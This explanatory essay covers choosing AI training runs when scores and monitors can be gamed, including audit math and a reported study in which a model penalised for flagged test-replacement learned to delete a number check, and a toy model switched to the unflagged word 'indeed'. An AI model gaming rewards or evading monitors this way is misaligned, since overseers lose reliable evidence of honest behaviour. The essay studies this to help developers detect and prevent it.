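*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* likewise argues that all training puts pressure on some proxy for desired behaviour, so there is no principled reason to allow training on a model's behaviour but forbid training on its internals. But it rates the loss of a clean test as the strongest concern about training on internals. The disagreement is mostly about how often training on a test improves the model and how often it teaches the model to evade the test. Researchers could measure this by training against one detector and checking how much worse several others become at catching bad behaviour.

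### Keeping the first run that passes

The 50 per cent figure applies to a developer who accepts the first run to pass. If the runs are independent and come from a fixed mix of recipes, the accepted run is equally likely to game the metric whether it was the second attempt or the two-hundredth, because the developer never compares one run with another.

The same is true if the developer sets a pass mark on the selection score itself. In the earlier example of overlapping scores, honest runs score around 0, exploiting runs score around 2, and 2 per cent of runs exploit. With a pass mark of 1, the accepted run has a 10 per cent chance of being an exploiting run, however many attempts it takes. If the developer keeps the top scorer instead, that chance is 13 per cent in a batch of ten and 84 per cent in a batch of a thousand.

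A pass mark limits the damage only if it is low. In this example, raising it to 2 increases the exploit rate among accepted runs to 31 per cent. In the penalised *HackTrace* batch, a mark of 50 per cent on the visible test would accept five seeds. On average, these seeds pass all the tests on 30 per cent of problems, compared with 6.7 per cent for the top scorer.

The developer also has to set the mark in advance and stop at the first run that reaches it. Raising the mark every time a run clears it amounts to keeping the top scorer. Stopping early means giving up the best runs that don't game the metric, and these may score far above the mark.

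Runs of the same recipe often succeed or fail together, in which case the number of attempts matters again. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a recipe always produces good models and a 90 per cent chance that it never does. The detector is right 90 per cent of the time, as before, and its errors are independent between runs. If the first model passes, the probability that it is good is 50 per cent. If the first fails and the second passes, the probability that the second is good is 10 per cent. If the first two fail and the third passes, it is about 1 per cent. Each failure is evidence against the recipe, so a developer who retries until a model passes and ignores the failures will overestimate the chance that the model is good.

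### Changing the recipe after a failure

Most developers don't draw recipes at random. They look at what failed and change something, which lets information from the test into training. Whether this helps depends on what the change does:

| | Good models (%) | Bad models that pass (%) | All models that pass (%) | Passing models that are good (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipes | 10 | 10 | 18 | 50 |
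| Change that removes a cause of bad behaviour | 30 | 10 | 34 | 79 |
| Change that helps bad models evade the test | 10 | 50 | 54 | 17 |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate a real problem. The developer can see only the pass rate column, which makes the harmful change look better than the useful one. A developer who tries many recipes and keeps the one with the highest pass rate is again selecting by top score, but among recipes instead of runs.

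A dozen passes and failures carry far less information than the gradient updates of a whole training run, so this pressure towards evasion is much weaker than training on the test directly. The pressure is also weaker if the developer finds out why a model failed and fixes that cause, rather than trying changes until the failures stop. Overfitting to a test that only guides these changes is usually a smaller problem than overfitting to training data, but it still happens, so a developer who has revised a recipe many times needs a fresh test for the final model.

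### How much selection an audit allows

Many developers will still want the top-scoring run, but they can first use an audit to remove most of the runs that exploit the metric. If 2 per cent of runs exploit it, and the audit catches 90 per cent of those regardless of score and never rejects an honest run, then about 0.2 per cent of the remaining runs are exploiting ones.

The table compares the best-scoring of N unaudited runs with the best-scoring of N runs that passed the audit. It uses the earlier model, in which exploits outscore every honest run but have a performance of −2, while honest runs average 0.

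| Runs compared (N) | Winner exploits, no audit (%) | Winner exploits, after audit (%) | Expected performance, no audit | Expected performance, after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 2 | 0.89 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 87 | 18 | −1.40 | 1.68 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 87 | −2.00 | −1.32 |

An audit that catches nine in ten exploits lets the developer compare about ten times as many runs for the same risk. Among a hundred runs that pass the audit, the winner has an 18 per cent chance of being an exploit, compared with 87 per cent without the audit. Among a thousand, the chance is back to 87 per cent, because the pool then contains more exploits that the audit missed, and one of them is likely to score highest. The audit raises the best number of runs to compare from eight to about 45, and the winner's expected performance from 0.91 to 1.84.

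A second audit helps only if it catches exploits that the first one missed. If each audit misses one exploiting run in ten at random, two audits together miss one in a hundred, and the risk with a thousand survivors drops back to 18 per cent. But an audit may catch every exploit of nine common kinds and none of a tenth. Repeating that audit catches nothing new, because every exploit that reaches the final ranking is of the tenth kind.

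### Ranking models with a monitor that misses one kind of exploit

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* how such a blind spot affects the choice of a model. They trained Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model receives a file for its solution and a file with the test, and returns both. It earns full reward if the returned solution passes the returned test.

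The model can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the check that each number appears once, or changing the problem to an easier one. Ward and colleagues gave the training process a monitor that flags every replaced test and nothing else. They measured honest solutions with a separate test of their own, which a developer in this position would not have.

The study compared several training methods, with three seeds for most of them. One only rewarded passing. Another subtracted a penalty whenever the monitor flagged an attempt. Two others encouraged cheating during training, one through the prompt and the other through the model's internal activity, and removed the encouragement afterwards. A further model was trained only on programming problems it couldn't cheat on.

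Without a penalty, the model cheated on most attempts by replacing the test. With the penalty, it completely stopped replacing the test but learned to delete the number check, which it did on about 26 per cent of attempts. Ward and colleagues report similar results for different sizes of penalty.

They then ranked the models as a developer might, by visible reward minus twice the rate of flagged exploits. When they excluded their own method, the penalty ranked first, although the model trained with it used exploits in 28 per cent of attempts, up from 4.7 per cent before this training.

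Increasing the weight on flagged exploits can't fix this ranking, because some exploits aren't flagged. A model that replaces the test on 28 per cent of attempts loses 0.56 points, while one that deletes the number check equally often loses nothing and still gets the reward. Multiplying the flagged rate by two hundred instead of two would leave the penalised model's score unchanged and lower the scores of rivals that cheat openly. The penalised model had also been trained against the monitor, so a clean result from that monitor was much weaker evidence of honest behaviour for it than for the others.

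The experiment supports saving a test for the end, but it doesn't show that training against a test is useless. The penalised model cheated much less often than the model without a penalty, though the developer could no longer see the cheating that remained. Ward and colleagues also chose environments and monitors in which penalties lead to evasion, and they did not measure how often that happens in practice.

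The same pattern appeared in six toy environments with a much smaller model. In one, the model answers simple questions and earns extra reward for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor flags the first three words but not "indeed". When training penalised flagged answers, the model learned to add "indeed", for example by saying that a banana is indeed yellow. Discarding flagged answers from training, instead of penalising them, also left high rates of exploits that the monitor couldn't detect.

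### Sending flagged behaviour to removable parameters

Ward and colleagues propose an alternative called GRAFT, which uses the monitor to decide which part of a model learns from an attempt rather than how the attempt is rewarded. They add two small sets of neurons to a frozen model. Flagged attempts update only one set, while unflagged attempts update both. After training, they delete the set that learned from the flagged attempts. Evading the monitor brings no extra reward, so training doesn't push the model to learn how. Alongside this, they train the remaining set by itself on programming problems that the model can't cheat on.

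Before the deletion, the model replaced the test on up to 38 per cent of attempts. Afterwards, it used an exploit of any kind on 1.6 per cent, averaged over eight seeds. On a version of the game that makes cheating impossible, its solve rate was 16 to 19 percentage points higher than the original model's, depending on which of the paper's figures is used. The other exploits never became common, probably because the model already got full reward by replacing the test and gained nothing by exploring further.

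Routing lets a developer cut an exploit out of a network, which normally isn't possible, but only if the developer sets it up before training. When the researchers skipped the routing and let every attempt update both sets, the model still used the exploit on about 22 per cent of attempts after they deleted one set.

GRAFT also depends on the flagged exploits resembling the unflagged ones. In a toy addition task, swapping which exploits the monitor could detect left the final model exploiting about 60 per cent of the time. Because the deletion targets flagged behaviour, a low rate of that behaviour afterwards is weak evidence of honesty, and a developer choosing among GRAFT runs would still need another test.

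### What simpler rules give up

Several rules for choosing a run need no new training method. The table compares them for a batch of 100 runs under the assumptions used for the audit. The best honest run in such a batch has an expected performance of 2.5, so the gap between 2.5 and each rule's result shows how much performance that rule loses.

| Rule | Kept run exploits (%) | Expected performance |
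|---|---|---|
| Keep the top scorer | 87 | −1.4 |
| Keep the middle run | Almost 0 | 0.0 |
| Keep the tenth-best run | Almost 0 | 1.4 |
| Keep the top scorer on held-out tasks, where luck counts as much as ability | Almost 0 | 1.8 |
| Inspect runs from the top down, catching 90 per cent of exploits, and keep the first to pass | 18 | 1.7 |
| Keep the top scorer among runs that pass two independent audits, each of which also rejects 10 per cent of honest runs at random | 2 | 2.3 |

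Held-out tasks work well in this table because the exploit doesn't raise scores on them. Results on real tasks may be less clear. Ward and colleagues also tested their models on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCode. The penalised models solved 71 per cent of HumanEval, compared with 61 per cent for the original model, so HumanEval gave little sign of a problem. On LeetCode, the penalised models passed slightly fewer hidden tests than the original model. They also wrote the visible answers into their code on 29 per cent of attempts, compared with 9 per cent for the original, but with three seeds this difference is only about two standard errors.

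Choosing by HumanEval would have favoured the model trained only on the programming problems, which scored 75 per cent. That model didn't learn to cheat at the arithmetic game, but it barely improved at the game either. Choosing by a held-out task can avoid an exploit and still favour a run that is mediocre at the job the developer wants done. A task closer to that job measures the right skill better but is more likely to share the original test's loophole.

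Keeping a middling run did well in the penalised *HackTrace* batch, but keeping the exact middle run gives up all the benefit of selection. Keeping the tenth-best of a hundred recovers more than half of that benefit and is safe as long as fewer than ten runs exploit the metric. If the true exploit rate were 15 per cent instead of 2, the tenth-best run would be an exploiting one about 94 per cent of the time. The developer has to guess the rate, and a wrong guess can be as bad as keeping the top scorer.

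Auditing runs from the highest score down, and stopping at the first that passes, gives the same winner as auditing every run, because a run's audit matters only if no higher-scoring run has passed. In this example it takes 2.6 audits on average instead of a hundred, so the developer can make each one thorough. The IBM audit of program searches saved work in the same way.

Reading a sample of the winning run's attempts by hand can also reveal exploits that an automatic monitor doesn't cover. If a model cheats on 28 per cent of attempts, ten random attempts will include at least one example 96 per cent of the time, though the reader still has to recognise it. An exploit that appears in 1 per cent of attempts would turn up in only about 10 per cent of such samples. Reading ten attempts from each of a hundred runs would also take far longer than checking only the winner.

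Inspection can also reject good runs, and the harm depends on which ones it rejects. If an audit wrongly rejects a random tenth of honest runs, the best remaining run scores about 2.46 instead of 2.50. If it rejects the top tenth because unusually good solutions look suspicious, the best remaining run scores about 1.2. Such an audit could easily have rejected the signal-forwarding rules that seemed too few to work.

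**Requiring several scorers to agree** looks best in the table, but none of these studies selected whole runs that way, so the case for it is based only on calculation. The benefit also depends on the scorers making different mistakes. If both audits miss the same exploits, the risk rises from 2 per cent back to 18 per cent, and the second audit adds only false alarms. Two language models that read the same code with similar instructions could easily miss the same exploits. A hidden test suite and a person reading the code are less likely to, because an exploit would have to produce correct outputs on unseen problems and also look like a real solution.
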